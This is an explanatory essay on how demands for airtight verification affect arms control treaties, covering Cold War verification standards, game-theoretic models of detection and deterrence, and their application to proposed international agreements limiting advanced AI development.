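# Demands for Airtight Verification as an Obstacle to International Agreements

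## The dispute and the standards of verification

Arms control agreements commit states to limiting, reducing or giving up certain weapons or military activities. The parties seldom trust one another, so most agreements provide for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party is complying. No verification system catches every violation. Under many draft treaties, a government would detect most violations, probably including the large ones, but miss some others.

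If a government signs a treaty it cannot fully verify, a rival may cheat on a small scale without its knowledge. But a government that refuses to sign until detection improves leaves the rival free to do openly, and on any scale, what the treaty would have forbidden. The harm from refusing is easy to overlook, because a treaty that never enters into force produces no violations or scandals. Signing can also do harm, especially if a government cuts its own forces or relaxes its watch because it believes the other side has complied. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over these risks for four decades. The argument continued after the Cold War over nuclear testing and biological weapons, and since 2023 it has returned in debates on whether states could agree to limit artificial intelligence.

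### Basic terms

In the *Introduction* to *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1985, the physicist Allan Krass distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring is the collection of data, for example by photographing a missile base from a satellite, recording a tremor with a seismograph, or reading the other side's scientific journals. Verification includes monitoring, but it also requires specialists to process the data and try to identify whether an event breaks the treaty, and political leaders to evaluate how much it matters. Krass observes that people agree fairly easily on what the evidence shows but far less easily on what it means. The former US negotiator Edward Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, likewise describes verification as a judgment about compliance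 that governments make at the political level.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, antennas and seismographs, which it uses without the other side's help. The nuclear treaties of the 1970s relied on them. As the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* explained in January 1988, the parties also promised not to interfere with each other's equipment or hide forbidden activities from it. On-site inspection goes further by giving foreign or international inspectors access to a place inside the inspected state.

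Monitoring also produces false alarms, which suggest a violation when the other party has complied. Designers can reduce them only by making the system less sensitive to real violations. Krass illustrated the difficulty with a rule in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) of 1979, which forbade changes of more than 5 per cent in the payload capacity of an existing missile. Instruments might establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. A government that protested at every such reading would often accuse an innocent party, but if it waited for certainty it would leave real violations unchallenged.

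Governments fear breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability, more than any other violation. Risk in this field is the probability that a violation succeeds multiplied by the harm it would do, so breakout is a serious risk even where it is unlikely. Analysts can sometimes calculate the probability. For underground nuclear tests, they know how seismic signals weaken with distance and how noisy each station is, so they can calculate the chance that a network would miss an explosion of a given size. They have no comparable way to measure a treaty's main benefit, a lower risk of war, so comparing risk with benefit remains a matter of judgment.

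### From "adequate" to "effective"

The official US standard developed during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which capped American and Soviet missile forces in the 1970s. President Richard Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the US delegation, and Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law in 1977. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" as less ambiguous, Krass reports in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if US intelligence would detect, in time for an effective US response, any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance.

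This definition openly tolerates small violations. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, defended it before the Senate by arguing that the Soviet Union faced what he called a double bind. Cheating too small to notice would bring no military gain worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would become visible early enough for the United States to counter it. The argument depends on the size of the existing arsenals. Both sides already had so many weapons that shifting the balance would have required a big programme of building, testing and deployment, which would have been hard to hide.

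A proposed halt to the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in nuclear weapons, shows how much cheating the standard could allow. Its proponents would have considered the halt adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production greater than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. That is 1 per cent of the stockpile a year, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of weapon-grade plutonium. This annual amount is marginal compared with the existing stockpile but enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Krass pointed out that the cheater would still have to turn the material into weapons and provide delivery systems in secret. Brown thought the real problem was political, because if critics accused a president of tolerating that many Soviet bombs a year, the charge would probably appear on the front page of the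 *New York Times*.

Opponents of the 1970s standard objected on two grounds, which Krass labelled legalistic and metaphysical. Legalists held that every breach matters, because small breaches show whether a party can be trusted and a state that ignores them will lose credibility when it protests against large ones. This comes close to demanding airtight verification, under which almost any violation, however small, must be detectable. The metaphysical school began from suspicion, and its favourite maxim came from the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass answered that this is true by definition of any state, honest or not. Although evidence can prove a violation, no amount of it can prove that none exists, so a government that insists on such proof will never find a treaty it can accept.

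A senator once told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would take it if her husband said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". His reply illustrates the main argument for the adequate standard, which is that the alternative to an imperfectly verified treaty is usually no treaty.

Ronald Reagan's administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the new standard two principles. First, negotiators would choose limits for their strategic importance and then devise whatever measures were necessary to verify them, even where satellites alone would not suffice. Second, verification should both detect real threats in time and make ambiguous situations less likely. *The Verification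 Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the change as a move to a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection. The administration had concluded that SALT II and the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests both failed that test.

Dewey argued that the assumptions behind the older standard had failed. The possibility of detection had not deterred the Soviet Union from building a large missile-tracking radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. US intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there. Once the United States had found it, complaints to the joint commission that handled such disputes achieved little. The failure of those complaints is a stronger objection than the delay, because prompt detection is worth much less if no response follows.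 Eighteen months is a long gap, but a radar of that size takes years to build, and the United States found it before the Soviet Union had finished it.

Krass thought the new word "little more than a semantic and symbolic device". He also warned that a government which accepted only unambiguously verifiable agreements would have to give up a chemical weapons ban and a comprehensive test ban. In 1985 he expected states to be slow to admit inspectors even to declared weapons facilities, but two years later the Soviet Union agreed to do so. Those who had held out for inspection could claim that patience had brought better terms, although the arrival of a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, makes it hard to say how much credit they deserve.

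### Nitze's formula and the hidden missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, defended it a week later in an address preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He said the United States must be able to "detect any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately". In the best-known version of this standard, which he gave the Senate in 1988, the response must come early enough to deny the violator the benefit of the violation. Nitze called this "effective" verification, though in substance it is very close to the "adequate" standard of the 1970s. The real change was in the treaty's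 means of verification. American inspectors would count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to the former bases at short notice and monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads.

Nitze acknowledged that, despite all this, the Soviet Union might still be able to hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of ruling this out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. He argued that the United States did not need such a guarantee, because it could detect missile tests, the training of crews and the maintenance of bases. A secret missile force that went without these would soon cease to be militarily significant.

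Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, charged that the Soviet Union was already concealing between 165 and 300 SS-20s, which would carry roughly 500 to 900 warheads at three per missile. The official estimates did not rule out his charge. Moscow had declared 650 missiles. The *New York City Tribune*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the State Department and the CIA now put the total at 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated 1,000 to 1,200. Satellites could not settle the question because they are poor at detecting mobile missiles under a roof.

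With the same satellites and inspectors, then, the treaty passes under Nitze's formula even if Helms was right about the number, provided that hidden missiles decay into uselessness, but it fails an airtight standard if a single missile can escape detection. The disagreement depends on how useful an untested missile in a shed would be. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, said that such a cache would quickly lose its military effectiveness. That answer would not satisfy a critic who thought that even unreliable warheads could intimidate Western Europe in a crisis. Another critic in the press complained that the Soviet Union could aim its SS-25 intercontinental missiles, which the treaty left alone, at the SS-20's old targets. This is a fair objection to the value of the treaty, but it also means that Moscow had little to gain from hiding SS-20s.

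Verification of the INF Treaty did fail to detect some missiles. Paula DeSutter, who headed the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to January 2009, recounts the case in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The treaty also required the Soviet Union to eliminate a shorter-range missile, the SS-23. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its own SS-23s, and the United States learned for the first time that East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, none of them parties to the treaty, had the missiles. In 1991 Washington concluded that the Soviet Union had probably violated the agreement and had negotiated in bad faith. A legalist would find the episode damning, but it counts for less on Nitze's test unless the missiles gave the Warsaw Pact a capability that mattered in those two years.

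### The assessment that US law requires

American treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress has ensured that verification comes up when the Senate considers one. Section 306 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Verification of compliance*, requires the secretary of state to report to Congress on the degree to which the United States can verify the components of any agreement it has concluded. The secretary must assume that the other party could use every form of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit and could alter its standard practices to impede verification.

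Congress passed the original provision in August 1977. In November 1999, a month after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty, Congress removed the word "adequately" from the opening clause, which now refers only to ensuring that the United States can verify its agreements. The law requires an assessment of the degree to which an agreement can be verified but sets no minimum. DeSutter, whose office prepared these assessments for the secretary's signature, explains in The Foreign Service Journal that senators will probably also receive a separate monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies. If effective verification is not possible, she writes, the administration should say so, but it may still pursue the agreement if it judges that to be in the national interest. She notes that the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention even though officials had rated its verifiability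 as low throughout the negotiations.

The requirement also gives opponents a procedural way to delay a treaty. In February 1988, according to a press report in the CIA file, Helms asked the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee to put off finishing the INF hearings until the committee had an adequate verification report.

### Three positions

Hardly anyone in this debate openly asks for perfect verification. DeSutter writes that no agreement is 100 per cent verifiable, and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former secretary of defense and a critic of lax treaties, told senators much the same in 1988. The disagreement is over how large a gap in verification is tolerable and what governments really want when they complain about it.

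One group holds that strict verification demands block treaties that would make their parties safer. Its classic argument is Brown's double bind. Ifft calls the right standard "good enough" and adds that no inspector could ever certify with complete confidence that no illegal nuclear weapon exists anywhere in the world. An advocate of the test ban, writing in the same issue of The Foreign Service Journal as DeSutter, applied this reasoning to nuclear tests, arguing that no cheater could be confident of hiding an explosion big enough to threaten US security. Supporters also point to what a government loses by waiting. When critics, including DeSutter, attacked the verification provisions of New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, the Arms Control Association's *Latest Critique of New START Verification Misses Mark* replied that every day of delay deprived the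 United States of the insight that inspections would have provided. The argument is weakest where a small violation has large effects, or where a government that detects cheating would do nothing about it.

DeSutter takes the opposite view. She would call an agreement effectively verifiable only if American and allied means of detection exceed the other side's means of evasion, the treaty suits US needs given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation, and remedies exist that could reverse the damage in time. Inspection alone does not meet these conditions. In The Foreign Service Journal, she describes an inspection as a snapshot of one place at one time, under the host's control. North Korea let inspectors into only three of the many buildings at its Yongbyon nuclear site. Even inspectors who find a cask of fissile material may be unable to tell when a state produced it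 or for what purpose.

DeSutter's main worry is "feel-good verification", an inspection system with almost no chance of finding a violation. Observers see inspectors at work and conclude that the threat is gone. Their government then neglects other tools that might have reduced the threat, while the other side gains an incentive to cheat because it knows detection is unlikely. A weak treaty can therefore be worse than none, but only if the government overestimates its own treaty, which the candid assessment she recommends is meant to prevent. Her point about remedies is harder to answer. States that trade with a violator, as many European countries did with Iran, hurt themselves at home by enforcing a treaty, and the parties to a treaty that nobody enforces may decide that their own compliance is foolish or dangerous.

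In the *Conclusion* to SIPRI's 1985 book, Krass instead argued that disputes about verification are "very often surrogates" for disagreement about military doctrine and about whether arms control is desirable at all. People who believed that nuclear weapons serve only to deter a nuclear attack could tolerate fairly large shifts in the balance and found treaties verifiable. Those who thought that even a marginal superiority brought political power wanted every missile counted. Three administrations gave the SALT agreements excellent compliance reports, and then a fourth rejected them on the same evidence.

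Some of Krass's examples suggest deliberate tactics by both sides. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator in the first SALT round, recalled that Nixon had told the delegation to raise on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. Nixon must have known that this condition had little or no chance of acceptance. Some officials who called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable opposed any such ban. The Soviet Union also made proposals that it was confident Washington would refuse.

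A treaty's supporters can come under the same suspicion. Krass's SIPRI study describes how Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pressed intelligence analysts during the SALT talks for numbers that would help him negotiate. The *New York City Tribune* alleged similar pressure on the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1988 to lower its count of SS-20s. Krass accepted that many concerns about verification are genuine and that they are hard to separate from spurious ones. His thesis also leaves open whether a particular objection is correct, since a senator may oppose a treaty because of his views on nuclear strategy and still be right that the monitors would miss a violation. An objector who kept his conclusion after the gap in detection had closed would reveal that his concern about verification was a surrogate for another objection.

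### The cases and the evidence

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions. States began negotiating it in 1994, after Russia, France and the United States had declared moratoriums on testing, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *The Case for the CTBT* (2009). The treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors and for on-site inspections, but the inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

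The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Much of the relevant material and equipment is dual-use, meaning it also has uses in medicine and industry. The convention has no inspection system, and an attempt to add one by protocol failed in 2001.

Formal models can show how likely detection must be before a rational state prefers to comply. The Senate's debate on the test ban and the sensor data collected since can test Krass's thesis, because monitoring improved and one can see whether opinions changed with it. The negotiations on the biological protocol show how governments responded to a concrete inspection scheme. DeSutter's warning about cheaters can be compared with the compliance record of weakly verified treaties, and the value of any treaty depends on what national intelligence would have detected without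 it. Limits on AI have no compliance record, so the evidence consists of the public dispute since 2023, engineering studies of how inspectors might track the chips that train and run AI models, and estimates of what a state could gain from a hidden stock of those chips.

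## Formal models of when partial detection deters cheating

Harold Brown's double bind rests on the claim that a government does not need to catch every violation if the chance of detection makes cheating not worth the risk. Formal models make this claim precise enough to calculate with. They show how the probability of detecting a violation combines with the value a government places on cheating, and when even certain detection would not deter cheating. The models cannot supply either quantity for a particular case.

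### The deterrence condition

Take a state that is considering whether to cheat once on an agreement its rival is keeping. Let G stand for what it gains if it cheats undetected, L for what it loses if the rival catches it, and p for the probability that the rival does. Both G and L are differences from the payoff the state would get by complying. A cheater gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cheating is worse than complying when

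(1 − p)G − pL < 0, or equivalently p > G/(G + L).

Two invented cases show how much this threshold can vary. If a state would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if caught, any probability of detection above 4/10, or 0.40, deters it. If the gain is 50 and the loss is still 6, the threshold is 50/56, or 0.89. Deterrence justifies a demand for 99 per cent detection only if the gain might approach 99 times the loss.

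A detection probability just above 0.40 was low by the standards of US intelligence in the 1970s. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports the scale that Brown described in 1979, on which a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence" and a 10 to 50 per cent chance as "low". Even a "low" chance of detection can deter a state that has more to lose than to gain from cheating.

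The loss L includes the benefits the state would lose if the agreement collapsed, as well as sanctions and any weapons the rival builds in response. An agreement its parties value more therefore needs less detection to deter cheating. In these terms, Brown's double bind means that G and p rise together, so the violations that are hardest to detect also offer the least gain. His critics could accept all his estimates of p and still reject the treaty if they estimated G to be much higher.

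The observing government also has to guess at G. A detection probability of 0.60 would deter a rival that stood to gain 4 in the example above, but not one that stood to gain 50. And the formula assumes that the rival weighs average outcomes and knows roughly how good the monitoring is. A ruler who badly underestimates the monitors may cheat even when cheating would, on average, leave him worse off.

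### Repeated looks, late detection and weak responses

Monitors usually look more than once. If each look has a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation, the chance that twelve independent looks all miss it is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 0.28. The chance of detection is therefore 0.72, above the 0.40 threshold.

This result depends on the looks being independent, which they often are not. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the cheater has found a hiding place the monitors cannot see into, and that otherwise each look has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the violation. The average chance per look is still 10 per cent, but twelve looks detect the violation with probability 0.47 rather than 0.72, and no number of further looks could raise that above 0.50. For example, more passes by the same satellites over the places analysts already knew to check would not have found the Krasnoyarsk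 radar sooner. A different kind of sensor, or a defector, adds more to the chance of detection than another look of the same sort.

Each additional violation a cheater needs also raises the chance of being caught. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

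To see how much the difference between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered, suppose that 30 seismic events a year look suspicious, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test when they visit the site. Three inspections would then catch a single secret test with probability 0.10, and seven with probability 0.23. If there were five secret tests in a year, the probabilities of catching at least one would be 0.43 and 0.76. Neither quota offers much protection against a single test, but a single test also brings a much smaller gain than five.

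Detection deters less when it comes late, because a cheater that has already deployed its weapons keeps part of its advantage, which reduces L. In the example with G = 4 and L = 6, a remaining advantage of 3 cuts the net loss to 3 and raises the threshold to 4/7, or 0.57. If the remaining advantage is 6 or more, even certain detection does not deter. The need for early detection also reduces the number of looks that count. If a violation yields its advantage after four months, only four of twelve monthly looks come early enough, and their combined chance of detecting it is 0.34.

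A government may also detect a violation and do nothing. If it responds to only half the violations it finds, and an unpunished cheater keeps its gain, then p must exceed 0.80 rather than 0.40. If it responds to less than 40 per cent, even perfect detection cannot deter that cheater, so demanding better verification cannot make up for the government's weak resolve. This result formalizes DeSutter's point about remedies.

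### False alarms and ambiguous evidence

A more sensitive system produces more false alarms, and the chance of at least one rises with the number of sites, just as the chance of detection rises with the number of looks. If each of 100 honest sites has a 2 per cent chance of producing a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87. At 0.5 per cent per site, it would be 0.39.

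False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose that a complying state has a probability f of being wrongly accused by its rival and suffering the loss L. Cheating must then be worse than complying at that risk, so the detection probability needed to deter it becomes (G + fL)/(G + L). With G = 4, L = 6 and a false-alarm probability of 10 per cent, it rises from 0.40 to 0.46. If a state is certain to be punished whatever it does, it has nothing to lose by cheating.

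For this reason O'Neill objected to rating a verification system by its probability of detection alone. A government could get a perfect score by declaring a violation however weak the evidence, and the treaty would collapse. He proposed describing a system by a curve that shows the probabilities of a correct accusation and a false one for each standard of evidence the government might adopt. One system is better than another if it lets the government make correct accusations more likely and false ones less likely.

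O'Neill then applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The probability of a violation after an alarm depends on how often real violations and innocent activity set off the alarm, and on how likely the observer thought cheating was beforehand. If an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of violations and 2 per cent of innocent cases, an analyst who had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent should raise it to 31 per cent after an alarm, while one who had started at 50 per cent should raise it to 98 per cent. The two disagree even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Better sensors would narrow the gap between them, but some gap would remain unless the evidence were decisive.

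His most surprising result is that better monitoring can make the evidence more ambiguous, even though the Reagan administration wanted verification that would leave few ambiguous situations. Suppose the prior chance of cheating is 10 per cent under the alarm just described. After an alarm, the observer is 83 per cent sure of a violation. Now suppose that a new system catches 95 per cent of violations, with false alarms in only 1 per cent of innocent cases, and that the rival responds by cheating only 1 per cent of the time. Because cheating is now less likely, the observer is just 49 per cent sure after an alarm, which is close to the greatest possible uncertainty. Yet the chance of an undetected violation has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is O'Neill's.

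In O'Neill's deliberately simple model, only one side can violate, only the other can accuse, and neither can choose a half-measure. He meant it to clarify the structure of the decision, not to predict numbers. Still, it undercuts a standard that judges verification by how certain the inspecting government feels. O'Neill preferred the older test of timely response. He warned that a call to eliminate ambiguity was an attractive slogan for opponents who wanted to block worthwhile agreements.

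### Inspection games

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but the inspecting government may choose to save money on inspections when it expects the other side to comply. *Inspection games in arms control* defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that ideally induces the party to comply. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to the disarmament problems of the 1960s and presents it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. An ordinary test examines data that nobody is trying to falsify, whereas an inspector has to expect a cheater to choose the violation that the test is most likely to miss.

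The inspector's choices also affect whether the state cheats. Suppose that a visit finds a violation half the time, and that G = 4 and L = 6 again. If the inspector visits so often that the chance of detection exceeds 0.40, the state never cheats, and the inspector then has no reason to pay for visits. If the inspector visits too rarely, the state always cheats, and visits become worthwhile. The two sides therefore settle between these extremes, with the inspector visiting 80 per cent of the time, which makes the chance of detection exactly 0.40. The state cheats just often enough to make the visits worth their cost, which is 10 per cent of the time if a visit costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 20 to the inspector.

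If the technology improves so that a visit finds 80 per cent of violations, the inspector needs to visit only half the time to keep detection at 0.40, and the rate of cheating falls to about 6 per cent. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, describes this pattern as one of several "paradoxes of information": the better the verification technology, the less often governments will use it. His article covers agreements that no third party enforces and compares games in which the two sides move simultaneously with games in which they move in turn. It examines when an imperfectly verified agreement is desirable and which conditions would sustain it.

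In the small example, heavier punishment only allows the inspector to visit less often. It does not reduce cheating, because the state's rate of cheating depends on the inspector's costs and not on L. But an inspector that could commit to visiting slightly more than 80 per cent of the time, even when it expected to find nothing, would deter the state completely. This is an argument for writing routine inspections into a treaty rather than leaving each visit to the discretion of a government that may be short of money or eager to avoid a quarrel.

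### RAND's model of restraint between AI rivals

Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon extended this kind of analysis to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their 2026 RAND study, *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, they examine when two states could sustain mutual restraint even though neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

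The game has two stages. In the first, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what it needs for domestic purposes. The extra oversight might include compute registries (compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models), licences, facility audits and incident reports. In the second stage, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In every period, each state may comply, race openly or defect covertly.

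The stages are connected because a state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Each government must therefore build oversight before it knows whether the other will do the same. If one doubts that its rival's compliance will become verifiable, it may see little point in becoming transparent itself, and both can remain opaque even though both would prefer restraint. RAND concludes that the feasibility of restraint depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, and recommends that its rival consider offering technical assistance or shared monitoring.

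Fear of catastrophe can partly substitute for detection. A state that expects to suffer from a disaster its own defection might cause has a reason to hold back even if nobody is watching. If cheating adds an expected loss of K from catastrophe, whether or not the rival finds out, the threshold in the simple condition falls to (G − K)/(G + L). With G = 50, L = 6 and K = 30, it drops from 0.89 to 0.36. But a state may defect purely to reach AGI first and see little added danger in doing so. For that state, K is close to zero and the threshold returns to about 0.89, so only detection can deter it, as RAND finds.

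RAND also finds that detection deters less as AGI appears nearer. In a repeated game, a cheater's main loss is often the future cooperation it forfeits. Suppose each remaining month of cooperation is worth 1 to a state that could gain 4 by cheating. With twelve months left, L is 12 and the threshold probability of detection is 0.25. The threshold rises to 0.40 with six months left and to 0.80 with one. Once AGI arrives, no cooperation is left to withdraw, so no probability of detection is high enough. RAND suggests that only instruments that tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand could still deter cheating at that point. It advises governments to develop these instruments early, while the ordinary threat of punishment can still reinforce them.

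The model assumes that domestic oversight yields evidence a rival can check, and that punishment no longer works once AGI arrives. It shows only how these assumptions interact. There is some reason to doubt the first. A compute registry may reveal what private companies are doing, but a government that has decided to cheat could leave its own secret project off the copy it shows to others. Domestic oversight is therefore better evidence that companies aren't racing without authorisation than that the state isn't running a secret programme.

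*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the role of fear with a model that compares the AGI race to a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, the prize that would justify a first strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of striking, π the chance of destroying the other side's arsenal and D the damage from retaliation. A larger D therefore makes a state more cautious. In the paper's model of the AGI race, D disappears from the formula because waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the threshold for going ahead is the same however severe the catastrophe would be.

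The two results differ because they make different assumptions about the rival. If the rival will run the risk anyway, holding back does not make a side safer, so fear does not deter it. But if the rival is keeping an agreement, defecting creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and the self-deterrence RAND describes can operate. Fear of catastrophe may therefore help to preserve an agreement that both sides trust, but they cannot rely on it once they suspect each other of cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, similarly finds that cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

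Whether cheating is tempting depends on the payoffs a modeller chooses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some earlier work treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only because it expects the other to race. G is then negative as long as the rival complies, so no threat is needed and verification only provides reassurance. The paper itself models two states that can race or pause, and calculates how severe a catastrophe must be before pausing is in each state's interest. It treats the size of the lead as essential, since a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners on safety.

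### The cost of monitoring and the time to respond

Better detection costs more, and a treaty's benefits must justify the cost of monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) includes that cost in a game between two countries that agree to pause the most advanced AI development. In its illustrative example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. A country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so cheating is deterred when the chance of detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

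At that threshold, 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would still succeed. A government confident in its estimate of the rival's payoffs could accept this, because the rival would have no reason to attempt one. A government that doubted the estimate would want more protection. In Gan's example, however, each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, the amount it gains from cooperation. At the assumed cost, that gives at most a 49 per cent chance of detecting a breakout within the twelve months available at the start of the pause. Detecting 90 per cent of breakouts in that time would cost each country about 5.2, so insisting on it would prevent an agreement that a 32 per cent chance of detection could sustain.

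The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause. At the start, the weaker country is six months behind but would need twelve months to overtake a rival that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it would have less and less left to copy. Both countries keep accumulating chips, so a secret programme launched later would move faster, even though the visible gap has not changed.

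| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Detection rate needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

On these figures from Gan, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the two countries have equal compute and one is still six months behind, the one behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost.

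These dates depend heavily on invented inputs. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. His cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the military secrets that inspection might expose. He also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though in his own simulation a leader overtaken by a follower that broke out at the start of the pause would still finish first after resuming work. The ratio behind the 32 per cent threshold is more robust than the dates because it does not depend on the speed of AI progress, although it too changes with the payoffs.

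In the model, no amount of monitoring deters cheating unless a country that discovers a breakout would rather restart its own programme than wait. This condition holds in the main example. But when Gan substitutes the far higher risks of his underlying scenario, in which a full race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its rival can foresee this, so the prospect of detection does not deter it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made racing survivable enough. Some strategists would rely instead on a threat to attack a rival's AI programme, a proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects such threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint and assurance. Like a threat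 to restart, a threat to attack deters only if the rival believes that a government that has found a violation would accept the danger of acting on it.

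## When more inspection makes agreement harder

In most models of verification, including Gan's, monitoring costs money but does the inspected state no other harm. Governments have usually worried less about the money than about what else the inspectors would see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also shows a rival where the state is weak. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and many rivals would be better off if both sides spent less. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they so seldom agree to do so, because if inspections revealed nothing else, a state that meant to comply could open its territory until the other side was satisfied.

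### A floor and a ceiling for openness

Their model has two players, an arming state that may build weapons in secret and a monitoring state that watches it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a division of whatever the two dispute or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, accept the offer and invest in weapons. An investment succeeds only some of the time, so the monitoring state has a chance to detect it before it produces weapons. Satellites and spies provide some chance of detection, and inspectors raise that chance. But inspectors may also find targets, recruit informants or notice a shortage of ammunition, all of which would help the monitoring state in a later war or arms race.

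Without an agreement, the arming state builds weapons and keeps inspectors out. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that it keeps them out to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide the weapons programme, which the other side already assumes exists. A state with no weapons programme to hide would have the same reason to refuse inspection, so refusal is weak evidence of a hidden programme.

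In a workable agreement, inspection must make detection likely enough that secret arming is not worthwhile. This is the usual deterrence condition, and it sets a minimum level of openness. Inspection must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection can meet both conditions.

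Some invented numbers illustrate both cases. Suppose that any chance of detection above 0.40 deters the arming state, that satellites alone provide 0.20, and that each site opened to inspectors adds 0.05. Each site also gives the monitoring state information worth 1 in a war, and that state would abandon the agreement if the information were worth more than 7 in total. Any number of sites from five to seven will support a deal, and a government that insists on eight will get no agreement. Now suppose that the information from each site is worth 2. Deterrence still requires five sites, but the monitoring state would abandon the agreement if more than three were opened. No deal is then possible, even if both governments are reasonable and would prefer one to an arms race.

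Inspection can make agreement harder because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Even when the temptation was strong, the chance of detection would never need to reach 100 per cent, so airtight verification is not necessary in their model. The result assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that both sides know each other's prospects in a conflict.

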